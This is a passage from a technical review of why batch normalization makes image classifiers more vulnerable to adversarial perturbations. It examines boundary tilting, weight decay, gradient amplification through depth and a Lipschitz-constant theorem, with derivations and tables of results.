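Neither study used AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that has become a common standard since 2020 and includes one that needs no gradients. Galloway and colleagues say they did not intend a formal security evaluation. Some of the original networks are available for such an evaluation. The index to their paper's code, *batch-norm-vulnerability* (AngusG, 2019), lists trained versions of a 110-layer residual network with and without BN.

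### What later work adds

*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reports that, in its experiments, longer training made unnormalized networks more robust but did not improve networks with BN. This is only loosely consistent with the CIFAR-10 results of Galloway and colleagues, who trained for longer but also used a higher learning rate, and saw the robust accuracy of VGG8 with BN rise by 5 points. That network was still far less robust than the same network without BN.

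More recent papers tend to take the effect as given and do not measure it again. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an empirical finding that the paper's theory partly explains, and its main image experiments use only networks with BN. *Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (2025) compares several versions of BN under one-step attacks and PGD. The most robust version pulls the estimated means and variances towards a common value, a standard way to make noisy estimates less erratic. This suggests that the way BN estimates its statistics affects robustness, but the comparison includes no unnormalized network, so it cannot show how much BN itself reduces robustness. *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness* (Vlaar, 2025) says more cautiously that BN "was argued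 to be a cause" of vulnerability, then turns to adversarial training.

### In what sense BN is a cause

Galloway and colleagues use the word "cause" in their title, and the evidence supports it in one ordinary sense. Adding BN to a convolutional network, without changing the rest of the architecture or the training settings, makes the network less robust to PGD after standard training. Differences in clean accuracy, learning rate and attack strength change the size of the effect but do not remove it.

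It does not follow that the BN layers of a finished network are what makes it fragile. If a BN layer comes directly after a convolution, as it usually does, the fixed multiplier $a$ and offset $b$ that it applies in test mode can be absorbed into that convolution:

$$a\,(w^\top u + v) + b = (a w)^\top u + (a v + b),$$

where $u$ is the input to the convolution, $w$ its weights and $v$ its bias. The result is a network with no BN layers that gives the same output for every image, clean or attacked, and so has exactly the same robust accuracy. Deleting BN in this way after training gains nothing. What differs between the two networks in each pair is the function that training arrived at, and BN's contribution is to have steered training there.

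*Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (Awais, Shamshad and Bae, 2020) reports that the vulnerability disappears when the batch normalization layers use the mean and variance of the test batch instead of the running statistics. The learned weights are the same in both cases, so if the result holds, part of the vulnerability comes from the running statistics.

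## The view that batch normalization tilts the decision boundary

If BN makes classifiers more vulnerable by influencing which solution training reaches, those classifiers should have something recognizable in common. One proposal is that BN leads training to decision boundaries that separate two classes well but pass very close to most of the images. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where a classifier's answer changes from one class to another.

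Awais and colleagues write that Galloway and colleagues attributed the vulnerability to a tilting of the decision boundary. In the May 2019 text of their paper, Galloway and colleagues instead point to information that BN discards and to gradients that grow with depth, and they do not argue for tilting. But one of them, Thomas Tanay, had earlier developed a theory of tilted boundaries for linear classifiers, which can be extended easily to BN.

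### How a boundary can tilt without losing accuracy

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) first disputed the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that many tiny pixel changes add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score. They replied that the score of the unmodified image also grows with the number of pixels, so the change does not become larger relative to that score. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28-by-28 to 200-by-200 pixels. At each size they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of L2 length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, or about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

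On this view, a classifier is vulnerable because of the angle of its decision boundary. Real images fill only a thin slice of the space of all pixel grids. The boundary has to cut through the slice between the classes, but the training images do little to fix its angle outside the slice. If the boundary tilts until it is nearly parallel to the slice, a short step out of the slice is enough to cross it.

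To measure the lean, Tanay and Griffin compare a linear classifier with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose mean image is closest. The boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier lies halfway between the two means, at right angles to the line joining them. If $i$ and $j$ are the two means and $m(i)$ is the mirror image of $i$ in the classifier's boundary, they define the adversarial strength as

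$$s = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\lVert j - m(i)\rVert}{\lVert i - m(i)\rVert}\right).$$

For the nearest-centroid classifier, $m(i)$ lands exactly on $j$ and the strength is zero. For a strongly tilted boundary, $m(i)$ stays next to $i$, although the classifier gives it the opposite score, and the strength approaches 90 degrees. When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, $s$ equals the angle $\theta$ between the classifier's weight vector and the line joining the means. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, a web article that develops the same theory, derives the mean distance from the images to the boundary from this angle, for classes of equal size:

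$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert j-i\rVert\cos\theta.$$

A tilt of 60 degrees halves the distance, and a tilt of 85 degrees leaves 9% of it.

Tilting can be almost free. Suppose the boundary rotates towards a direction $z$ in which the images hardly vary. If they do not vary along $z$ at all, no image changes sides at any angle short of 90 degrees. If the data follow a normal distribution with variance $v$ in the original direction and $v_z$ along $z$, then rotating the weight vector from inclination $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ reclassifies a share

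$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

With $v = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, rotating the decision boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label of only 0.2% of the images. Two classifiers with nearly the same test accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how far their boundaries lie from the data.

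Tanay and Griffin argue that training tilts the boundary because of overfitting. They trained SVMs on the 3s and 7s at seven regularization strengths. The boundary of the most strongly regularized SVM was tilted 4 degrees from that of the nearest-centroid classifier, and the boundary of the least regularized one was tilted 83 degrees. Test error was lowest in between, so a moderate tilt improved accuracy and further tilting only fitted chance patterns in the training set. The weight vectors of the weakly regularized SVMs relied mostly on low-variance directions and looked like random noise.

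### From rescaled pixels to normalized channels

One of Tanay and Griffin's experiments resembles BN, though they did not study BN itself. They rescaled each pixel by its variation across the data before training the SVM, and chose the regularization that gave the best accuracy. The test error was 1.2%, slightly lower than before. The tilt was 86 degrees, more than that of any SVM trained on the raw pixels, including the barely regularized ones. The largest weights fell on pixels at the edge of the picture, where the variance was smallest, and an attacker could change the classifier's answer without touching the digit. They also tried whitening, which rescales the data's principal directions of variation instead of single pixels. The tilt was then practically 90 degrees, and a perturbation of length about $10^{-18}$ was enough to change the answer, though the error rate on ordinary digits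 was still only 1.5%.

BN rescales channels in much the same way. A made-up problem with two features shows how this affects training. The two classes are equally common and have means of $+(1, 0.05)$ and $-(1, 0.05)$. Within each class, the features are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.05. The second feature is twenty times smaller than the first but equally informative, since either alone would classify 84% of cases correctly.

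When logistic regression is trained on this problem from zero weights, the first gradient step points along the average of label times input, which is $(1, 0.05)$. This is the direction of the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives almost no weight to the small feature. Its accuracy is 84%, and the distance from a class mean to the boundary is 1.0.

Normalization divides each feature by its standard deviation over both classes together. The variance of each feature is its variance within a class plus the square of its class mean, which gives 2 for the large feature and 0.005 for the small one. The normalized class means are therefore at $\pm(0.71, 0.71)$, and the first gradient step weights both features equally. Converting back to the original coordinates divides each weight by its feature's standard deviation, so the direction becomes $(0.5, 10)$. Accuracy rises to 92% because the classifier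 now uses both features, but the distance from a class mean to the boundary falls to 0.10, and the tilt is 84 degrees.

The same change increases the distance to the boundary in normalized coordinates, from 0.71 for the classifier trained without normalization to 1.00 for the one trained with it. This increase does not imply greater robustness, because an attacker changes the pixels rather than the normalized values.

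The constant $c$ in the BN formula limits the damage. It hardly changes how BN scales a feature with variance 2, but it can greatly reduce how much BN scales up a feature with variance 0.005. The table shows the classifier after one gradient step for several values of $c$. The noise column shows results with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to both features, and the last column shows results against an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.2.

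| Training | Weight on small feature ÷ weight on large | Clean accuracy | Distance to boundary | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 0.05 | 84% | 1.00 | 84% | 79% |
| Normalized, $c = 0$ | 20 | 92% | 0.10 | 79% | 8% |
| Normalized, $c = 0.001$ | 17 | 92% | 0.11 | 81% | 12% |
| Normalized, $c = 0.01$ | 6.7 | 90% | 0.20 | 86% | 49% |
| Normalized, $c = 0.1$ | 1 | 85% | 0.74 | 85% | 78% |

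Normalization without $c$ has the same effects on a small scale that Galloway and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, with higher clean accuracy, somewhat lower accuracy on noisy inputs and much lower accuracy under attack. A large enough $c$ removes nearly all of these losses in accuracy, along with most of the gain in clean accuracy. Tanay and Griffin mention a similar remedy in a footnote, where they write that the extreme tilt after whitening would not arise if one set a minimum variance below which no direction is rescaled.

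In a network, the effect of a given $c$ depends on the weights that feed the layer. Shrinking those weights by a factor of ten divides the variances by a hundred, so $c = 0.001$ then has the effect that $c = 0.1$ had before. Training can also enlarge the weights until $c$ is negligible. Galloway and colleagues set $c$ to 0.001 in their MNIST experiments on depth. Their May 2019 paper reports no experiment that varies $c$, so the effect shown in the table remains a prediction for deep networks.

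### The same destination, reached sooner

In the two-feature problem, the logistic loss on the raw features has its minimum at weights of $(2, 40)$, which is the same direction as $(0.5, 10)$. Unnormalized training without regularization would reach the same tilted solution, with the same 92% accuracy and distance of 0.10, so BN does not create the tilt.

Training without normalization would take far longer. At a learning rate of 1, the weight on the small feature grows by at most 0.025 per step, so it needs at least 1,600 steps to reach 40. With normalized features, the direction is correct after one step. The difference comes from the shape of the loss. At the start of training on the raw features, its curvature is 534 times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. After normalization the ratio is 3. In this example, the fast training that makes BN attractive therefore also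 produces the tilt, while unnormalized training that stops early ends before the weight on the small feature has grown much.

Training ends at the same place here because the classes overlap, which gives the loss a single lowest point. When a classifier can separate the training data perfectly, as large networks usually can, the logistic loss keeps falling as the weights grow and has no lowest point. The direction in which the weights grow then depends on the training method. Galloway and colleagues cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent on a linear model finds the boundary with the widest margin. *The Implicit Bias of Batch Normalization in Linear Models* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2023) proves that with BN, gradient descent converges to a uniform-margin classifier, which gives all training examples the same margin. BN can therefore change where training ends on separable data, as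 well as how fast it gets there.

### Why weight decay should reduce the tilt

If unnormalized training is safe only while it is incomplete, something has to hold it back, and weight decay can do that. The argument, which Tanay contributed to the paper by Galloway and colleagues and which *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* sets out at length, concerns the scale of the loss. A linear classifier's score $w^\top x + b$ equals the signed distance $d(x)$ from the image to the boundary, multiplied by the length of the weight vector. The logistic loss on an image with label $y$ is therefore

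$$\ln\!\left(1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert\, y\, d(x)}\right),$$

and $\lVert w\rVert$ controls how sharply the loss reacts to distance.

When the weight vector has length 10, moving a misclassified image from one unit on the wrong side of the boundary to the boundary itself lowers its loss by 9.3. Moving a correctly classified image from one unit to two units away from the boundary lowers its loss by only 0.00005. Training therefore depends almost entirely on the misclassified images, and it will tilt the boundary a long way to classify a few more of them correctly. When the weight vector has length 0.1, the same two moves lower the loss by 0.051 and 0.046. Every image counts about equally, so training increases the mean distance of all the images from the boundary, and the nearest-centroid classifier is the one that maximizes this distance. Weight decay keeps the weight vector short, which keeps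 the trained boundary close to that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

*A New Angle on L2 Regularization* tests this on every pair of MNIST digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 regularization strengths. Training error was lowest under weak regularization, mean distance to the boundary was greatest under strong regularization, and test error was lowest in between. Pairs that are hard to separate, such as 7s and 9s, produced more tilt than easy pairs, such as 0s and 1s.

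But the distance in the formula is measured in the coordinates the weights act on, and BN changes those coordinates. In the two-feature problem, strong weight decay applied after normalization pulls the classifier towards the nearest-centroid classifier of the normalized features, which has the tilted direction $(0.5, 10)$ in the original coordinates. This is why the regularized SVMs of Tanay and Griffin were still tilted by 86 degrees after pixel normalization. They concluded that a penalty on squared weights prevents the strongest adversarial examples only if the classifier works directly on pixel values. So in a network with BN, weight decay should help where it acts on weights applied to the raw image or an unnormalized layer, and should help less elsewhere.

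### Image size, one BN layer and weight decay

Galloway and colleagues also used weight decay to test whether networks become more vulnerable as images get larger. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had argued that they do, with vulnerability growing as the square root of the number of pixels. Their experiments used networks with BN, and Galloway and colleagues suspected that BN caused the pattern that remained after training.

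Galloway and colleagues began with a model with a single linear layer, and enlarged the 28-by-28 MNIST digits to widths of 56, 84 and 112 pixels by repeating pixels. They used the fast gradient sign method, which is the best possible L-infinity attack on a linear model, with a budget of 0.1 in standardized units. Without weight decay, the model's accuracy under attack was 53.9% at the original size, about 18% at a width of 56 and about 5% at 84. With weight decay, accuracy under attack stayed between 96% and 100% of the original figure at all three larger sizes, while clean accuracy fell by about 1% at most. They conclude that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with image size. However, this result is qualified by their use of a stronger penalty for larger images, which rose from 0.01 to 0.0225 to 0.05, roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

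They then trained a small fully connected network with two hidden layers, with or without BN on one of them. They attacked it using PGD with 100 steps and the same budget, starting from the unmodified image. For the runs with weight decay, they reused the penalties from the linear model without further tuning. They did not report runs with weight decay at the original size. All figures are percentages.

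| Image width | BN layer | Clean, no weight decay | Under attack, no weight decay | Clean, weight decay | Under attack, weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | no | 98.0 | 66.7 | | |
| 28 | yes | 97.9 | 22.9 | | |
| 56 | no | 98.2 | 53.2 | 97.6 | 87.9 |
| 56 | yes | 98.2 | 8.6 | 96.2 | 66.2 |
| 84 | no | 98.3 | 47.6 | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| 84 | yes | 98.3 | 6.1 | 93.3 | 65.1 |

At the original size, adding one BN layer lowered accuracy under attack by 44 points but changed clean accuracy by only 0.08. This fits a tilt along low-variance directions, which does not lower clean accuracy and need not raise it.

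Weight decay made both kinds of network far more robust and removed the dependence on image size. At a width of 56, it raised the accuracy of the network with BN under attack from 8.6% to 66.2%, about the same as the unnormalized network at the original size without weight decay. The network with BN lost 2 points of clean accuracy at this width and 5 points at a width of 84. The unnormalized network lost 0.6 and 1.3 points, and its accuracy under attack rose to 87.9% at both widths. At a width of 56, weight decay halved the gap in accuracy under attack between the two networks, from 45 points to 22. The linear theory predicts roughly this pattern, with weight decay working less well behind a normalization layer.

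Galloway and colleagues also tested their models on 100 MNIST images altered so that a person would see a different digit but a classifier would tend to keep its original answer. Their models with weight decay labelled 86% of these images correctly, and their models with BN labelled 74% correctly. The sample is small, but the test usefully complements the others because it penalizes a network for being too insensitive.

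Ioffe and Szegedy reduced weight decay when they added BN. If the argument about loss scaling is right, this combination is risky because BN makes the decision boundary tilt quickly and reducing weight decay weakens the penalty that limits the tilting.

### How far the linear account carries over to deep networks

A linear classifier has one flat boundary, and a single angle describes its tilt. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* acknowledges that a neural network's boundary is curved, so no single angle describes it. But networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, divide the space of images into many regions and act as a linear function within each one. Around any one image, the network is therefore a linear classifier that can be more or less tilted. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) shows that BN moves the borders of these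 regions to match the data, even when the weights are still random.

BN, however, rescales channels rather than pixels, and each channel is the output of a learned filter. Consider two neighbouring pixels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and two filters whose weights all have absolute value $1/\sqrt 2$, one that adds the pixels and one that subtracts them. The sum has a variance of 1.99 and the difference a variance of 0.01. BN divides the sum by 1.41 and the difference by 0.1, so it enlarges the difference fourteen times relative to the sum. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on each pixel also has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both channels before BN. After BN, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.07 in the sum channel and 1.0 in the difference channel, where it is as large as the signal.

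The example suggests how BN could lead the later layers of a network to use faint, fine-grained patterns early in training. It also fits the corruption results on CIFAR-10-C, where noise was the only corruption that consistently hurt the networks with BN. Fog changes neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so it would largely cancel in a channel that subtracts them. But the filters are trained, and the linear theory does not predict how often a real network has channels like the second one.

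Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved something close to the tilting account for simple networks without BN. They assume that the data lie exactly on a flat subspace that leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused, and they train only the hidden weights. A training step can change those weights only along directions in which the data extend. In the unused directions, the weights keep the random values from which they started. They have no effect on any real image, but a perturbation can exploit them. With high probability, the part of the network's gradient that points in unused directions has a length of at least

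$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $k$ the number active for the image in question. If half the units are active and half the dimensions unused, this comes to 0.35. When the unused dimensions far outnumber the hidden units, Melamed and colleagues also prove that a small perturbation in these directions changes the label. Starting from smaller weights or adding a penalty on squared weights makes the network more robust.

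Real images satisfy the assumption only approximately. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions hold 95% of the variance. The enlarged digits of Galloway and colleagues satisfy it exactly, because tripling the width and height turns each pixel into a block of nine identical pixels and leaves eight ninths of the dimensions unused. In those unused directions, only weight decay changes the linear model's weights. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.01, it shrinks them to a tenth of their initial size or less over fifty passes through MNIST's 60,000 images in batches of 128.

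Galloway and colleagues do not explain their image-size results this way, but one detail supports the explanation. They added random noise to the digits before enlarging them, so the noise stayed within the directions that the data use. As image size grew, accuracy on noisy images did not fall for either kind of network, but accuracy fell under attack, where the perturbation could use every direction. Unused directions do not fully explain BN's effect, though, because the BN layer also lowered accuracy on this noise by 14 to 16 points.

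The evidence is thinner for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that the boundaries of ordinary deep networks are tilted along low-variance directions and that adversarial training removes the tilt. In support, it reports that adversarial examples lie closer to the set of natural images after adversarial training, and closer still when the training uses stronger attacks. However, it does not compare networks with and without BN. Galloway and colleagues measured accuracy under attack, not the direction of successful perturbations. A direct test would measure how much of each successful perturbation lies in low-variance directions, for the same architecture with and without BN. Kong, Liu and colleagues, in *Why does batch normalization induce the model vulnerability on adversarial images?*, still describe the reason for the vulnerability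 as unclear.

Some existing results allow an indirect test, and two of them go against the simplest version of the account. If BN only brought training to a tilted solution sooner, unnormalized networks should lose robustness as training continues. But when Galloway and colleagues trained an eight-layer VGG network without BN on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes instead of 150, lowering the learning rate along the way, its accuracy under attack was nearly 3 points higher. Perhaps 350 passes are still too few, or perhaps a deep network without BN is moving toward a different solution.

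The other result comes from Benz and colleagues' comparison of normalization layers. Batch and instance normalization enlarge weak channels relative to strong ones, whereas layer normalization uses one variance for the whole image and so preserves their relative sizes. If enlarging weak channels did the harm, layer normalization should do much less harm. Across the seven pairs of dataset and architecture, average accuracy under the L2 attack was 42.7% without normalization, 33.1% with layer normalization, 31.1% with batch normalization and 25.3% with instance normalization. This is the order expected from tilting, and on SVHN the difference between layer and batch normalization was 6 to 7 points. But layer normalization alone lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, compared with 12 for batch normalization, and rescaling channels relative to one another cannot have caused that 10-point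 loss.

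## The view that normalization amplifies perturbations through depth

Batch normalization and layer normalization both rescale their outputs to a fixed overall size. If each rescaling slightly enlarges a small disturbance, a network with many such layers could turn an invisible change to an image into a large change in the output. Galloway and colleagues favored an explanation of this kind, based on work by Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019). *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* mathematically analyzes untrained networks with batch normalization.

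### Gradient growth before training

Yang and colleagues studied fully connected networks with random weights, no skip connections, and BN before every activation function. "Mean field" refers to an approximation that becomes exact as layers grow infinitely wide. Each unit's input then follows a normal distribution, and the correlations between images describe the whole layer. The analysis sets the constant $c$ to zero and assumes that, deep in the network, every pair of images in the batch becomes equally correlated. This happened in simulations with ReLU and most other common activation functions. The gradients include each image's effect on the batch mean and variance, so the results apply to networks in training mode.

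In the main theorem, the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to a layer's activations grows by a constant factor per layer from the output back towards the input. This factor is above 1 for every non-constant activation function and is about 1.467 for ReLU with large batches. The length itself therefore grows by a factor of 1.21 per layer, or a factor of 46 over 20 layers.

A short calculation gives the same number. BN gives each channel a variance of 1 across images. ReLU then sets about half the activations to zero, which halves the squared size of a small perturbation. But it reduces the variance across images to $\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx 0.34$, so the differences between images shrink more than the perturbation does. The next BN layer enlarges both by the same factor to bring the variance back to 1, and the squared size of the perturbation changes by

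$$\frac{1/2}{\,1/2-1/(2\pi)\,}=\frac{\pi}{\pi-1}\approx 1.467.$$

Growth is faster with smaller batches. For a network with no activation function, the growth factor is $(B-2)/(B-3)$, where $B$ is the batch size. The values in the table come from the formulas of Yang and colleagues.

| Batch size | ReLU: squared gradient, per layer | ReLU: gradient length, 20 layers | Linear: squared gradient, per layer | Linear: gradient length, 20 layers |
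|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | × 3.08 | × 78,000 | × 2.00 | × 1,024 |
| 8 | × 1.79 | × 334 | × 1.20 | × 6.2 |
| 32 | × 1.52 | × 67 | × 1.03 | × 1.4 |
| 128 | × 1.48 | × 50 | × 1.01 | × 1.1 |
| Very large | × 1.47 | × 46 | × 1 | × 1 |

In the linear network, all the growth in a perturbation comes from each image shifting the batch statistics, so it disappears in large batches. In the ReLU network, most of the growth remains in large batches, even though one image hardly changes the statistics. Normalizing with fixed statistics of the same values would amplify a perturbation just as much. The objection that BN is only a fixed affine map at test time therefore refutes the linear version of the argument but not the ReLU version.

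Networks without BN have a milder form of the same problem. The usual initialization for ReLU networks doubles the squared size of the activations at each layer, which offsets the halving, so gradients do not grow. But different images become more alike with depth. If two images start at right angles, the distance between them shrinks about 4.4-fold over 20 wide layers, while a small perturbation keeps its size. With BN, the distance stays the same and the perturbation grows 46-fold. BN therefore makes the perturbation about ten times larger relative to the distance between images.

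The same reasoning does not explain the harm done by layer normalization. In a wide random network, the activations entering layer normalization for one image already average close to zero, so subtracting their mean changes little. Dividing by their size then doubles the squared perturbation, which cancels ReLU's halving of it and gives a growth factor of 1.

### What the rest of the batch contributes

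To illustrate the effect of stacking BN layers, Yang and colleagues passed two mini-batches of 64 points through a linear network with BN. In each batch, all the points but one formed a circle, and the remaining point was in a different position in each batch. The network applies the same affine map to every point in a batch, so each circle became an ellipse. The map depends on the batch statistics, so the one differing point gave the two batches different maps. The difference between the batches grew at every layer, and although they were almost identical at the input, they soon had little correlation.

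Galloway and colleagues repeated the demonstration with two classes of points on concentric circles. By the fourteenth layer, representations of the two classes from different batches had mixed, whereas without BN the classes stayed apart at any depth. They argued that a network that does not preserve relative distances between inputs will be less robust to attacks and other disturbances. However, this mixing occurs only when batches have different statistics. In test mode, the same linear network applies one affine map to every input, which cannot mix two concentric circles unless it flattens them.

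Gradient growth also limits how deep a trainable BN network can be. On MNIST, Yang and colleagues could not train ReLU networks deeper than about 50 layers at any batch size. Their rule of thumb, 16 divided by the logarithm of the growth factor, puts the limit at 42 layers for large batches. Networks of 10 to 50 layers did train, which is surprising given how unequal their gradients are at the start.

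The gradients that Yang and colleagues measured evened out after a single training step. The first update made the weights very large where the gradients were largest. Because BN cancels the scale of the weights before it, larger weights mean smaller gradients at that layer. This growth cannot have made the network less sensitive to the image, because rescaling the weights before a BN layer leaves the output unchanged for every image. The update also changed the direction of the weights, which could raise or lower that sensitivity. Yang and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the weights and hidden activations, so their results do not settle what happened to the gradient with respect to the input, or whether the explosion affects a trained classifier.

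### Depth and batch size in trained networks

Galloway and colleagues used the same training setup to measure robustness over a grid of depths and batch sizes. They trained fully connected ReLU networks on MNIST, with 384 units per layer and a learning rate proportional to the batch size. Networks with BN trained for 10 epochs, and unnormalized networks trained for 40 because they converged more slowly. They tested the networks on clean digits, digits with Gaussian noise, and digits attacked with the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random starting point.

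The unnormalized networks became more robust as depth increased, although those with 55 and 60 layers failed to train at large batch sizes because the learning rate was too high. With BN, clean accuracy collapsed beyond roughly the depth that Yang and colleagues had predicted. Galloway and colleagues also trained the BN networks for 40 epochs, and again both the shallow and the deep ones did badly under attack.

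The effect of batch size contradicts the simplest form of the amplification view. Before training, gradients grow fastest in small batches, so networks trained with small batches should be the least robust. Galloway and colleagues found the opposite in BN networks of up to about 25 layers, where robustness fell as batch size rose. Clean accuracy and robustness conflicted in these networks but not in unnormalized ones. Small batches may improve robustness because they make each image's activations vary from step to step, so the network learns to tolerate some disturbance. If so, this effect of training outweighs the gradient growth that the theory describes.

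They also estimated how much information a network's output holds about which training image it received. An output that reveals only the digit holds at least 3.3 bits, and one that identifies each of the 60,000 images holds 15.9. The lowest estimate for any BN network was 4.3 bits, and unnormalized networks were almost always near or below that value. In BN networks, the estimate passed 10 bits at around 40 layers, close to the depth at which training fails. These results fit the idea that deep BN networks enlarge differences unrelated to the label, but the estimates are for clean images, not adversarial ones.

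If depth drives the vulnerability, the gap between networks with and without BN should widen as layers are added, but it did not in the VGG experiments of Galloway and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy under L-infinity PGD was 15.0 points at 8 layers, 9.9 at 11 and 11.8 at 13, though the BN networks used a higher learning rate. For the pretrained ImageNet networks, it was 11.0 points at 11 layers, 8.5 at 13, 10.9 at 16 and 9.7 at 19.

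The 19-layer ImageNet network has eight more BN layers than the 11-layer one. At the rate for random ReLU networks, those layers would multiply the gradient by 4.6. Accuracy measures gradients only indirectly, so gradients could grow somewhat while the accuracy gap stays steady, but growth on that scale should have been visible. BN can also do harm without stacking, since a single BN layer lowered accuracy by 44 points in the small MNIST network that Galloway and colleagues used to study image size.

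### A theorem about the worst case

Soleymani and colleagues give the view its strongest mathematical form. They study the input Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F)=\sup_{X\ne Y}\frac{\lVert F(X)-F(Y)\rVert_F}{\lVert X-Y\rVert_F}.$$

Here $X$ is a mini-batch written as a matrix, with one example per row and one feature per column. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the Euclidean length of the matrix treated as a single vector. BN divides each column by its length. The main proof omits mean subtraction, and an appendix includes it.

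Each layer multiplies the batch by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects the features without changing any lengths, and then applies BN. There is no activation function, so any amplification must come from BN. The theorem states that for every depth $m$ there are orthogonal weights for which

$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m)\ \ge\ C\,e^{\gamma m},$$

with $C$ and $\gamma$ positive and independent of depth.

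A batch of two examples with two features each shows how this can happen. Suppose the examples are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 1+t)$. If $t=0$, the two columns are identical, so the matrix is rank-deficient, meaning its columns span fewer directions than they could. A 45-degree rotation replaces the two features with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$. The difference column is then $(0, t/\sqrt2)$. BN rescales it to length 1, which gives $(0, 1)$ for any positive $t$ and $(0, -1)$ for any negative $t$. The batches with $t=0.001$ and $t=-0.001$ are 0.002 apart before the layer and about 2 apart after it, so the layer amplifies the difference about a thousandfold.

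The proof extends this to many layers. It measures how evenly a matrix with $k$ rows and $k$ columns spreads over all directions, a property that Soleymani and colleagues call isotropy:

$$I(X)=\frac{\det(X^\top X)^{1/k}}{\operatorname{tr}(X^\top X)/k}.$$

Isotropy is 0 for a rank-deficient matrix and 1 when all columns have equal length and are at right angles to one another. The argument then has four steps:

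1. Take a batch $X_0$ that is almost rank-deficient, and remove its weakest direction to get a rank-deficient batch $Y_0$. The distance between them can be as small as one likes.
2. A random rotation followed by BN raises the isotropy of $X_0$ on average, by at least a fixed factor as long as isotropy is below a chosen target. Some rotation must do at least as well as the average, so use that one as the layer's weights.
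3. Repeat this at every layer. If $X_0$ starts exponentially close to rank deficiency, $m$ layers are still enough to reach the target.
4. The batch $Y_0$ passes through the same layers but stays rank-deficient, because neither a rotation nor a rescaling of columns can create a new direction. The two outputs are therefore a fixed distance apart, although the inputs were exponentially close.

The inequality in the second step comes from *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023), which uses it to show, in Soleymani and colleagues' summary, that linear networks with BN can avoid exploding gradients if the input batch meets suitable full-rank conditions. Soleymani and colleagues' own theorem shows what can happen when the batch nearly violates those conditions.

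The proof guarantees only slow growth. For two examples, two features and a target isotropy of 0.5, its constants give a lower bound of about $0.71\times1.049^m$, which is 1.8 at 20 layers and 86 at 100. The true Lipschitz constant can be far higher, and in the two-example batch it has no upper limit even for one layer, because halving $t$ doubles the amplification. So without the constant $c$, depth is not the reason the worst case is bad. With $c$, each layer has a maximum amplification, and growth over many layers becomes important. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion still holds qualitatively in that case. They also extend it to ReLU networks by adding a shift large enough that every ReLU receives a positive input and passes it on unchanged.

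The theorem concerns training mode, because BN computes the column lengths from the batch. With running statistics, the linear network would apply one fixed affine map to every image, and the rank of the batch would not matter. Soleymani and colleagues also use the theorem to construct an adversarial example by adding a linear classifier whose label changes after an exponentially small perturbation. But this classifier gives one label to the whole batch, and the perturbation may alter every image in it. An attacker usually changes one image, and a deployed network labels that image using statistics the attacker cannot influence.

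The worst case is also rare. Soleymani and colleagues built networks with two features per layer, choosing each rotation to raise isotropy as much as possible. For the pairs of inputs from the proof, the ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially with depth. For random pairs of nearby inputs, the median and 95th percentile of this ratio stayed nearly flat. Attackers search for bad cases, so rarity alone does not protect a network. However, the experiment used specially chosen weights and does not show that ordinary training produces such networks.

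### Noise within and outside an image's own patterns

Soleymani and colleagues derive a prediction for real images from the proof. A grayscale image is a grid of numbers that can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a vertical and a horizontal profile. The singular values are the strengths of these patterns. In CIFAR-10 images, the first few of the 32 patterns hold most of the energy, so the grid is close to rank-deficient. Noise that adds new patterns should therefore do more harm than equally strong noise that only changes the strengths of existing ones.

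The experiments covered small convolutional networks with BN on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images in the same format), and a pretrained 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The noise took four forms: independent noise on every pixel, one random offset per row, one random offset per column, and random changes to the singular values alone. For the 28-by-28 MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images, every noise sample was scaled to the same root-mean-square change per pixel before the result was clipped to the valid range.

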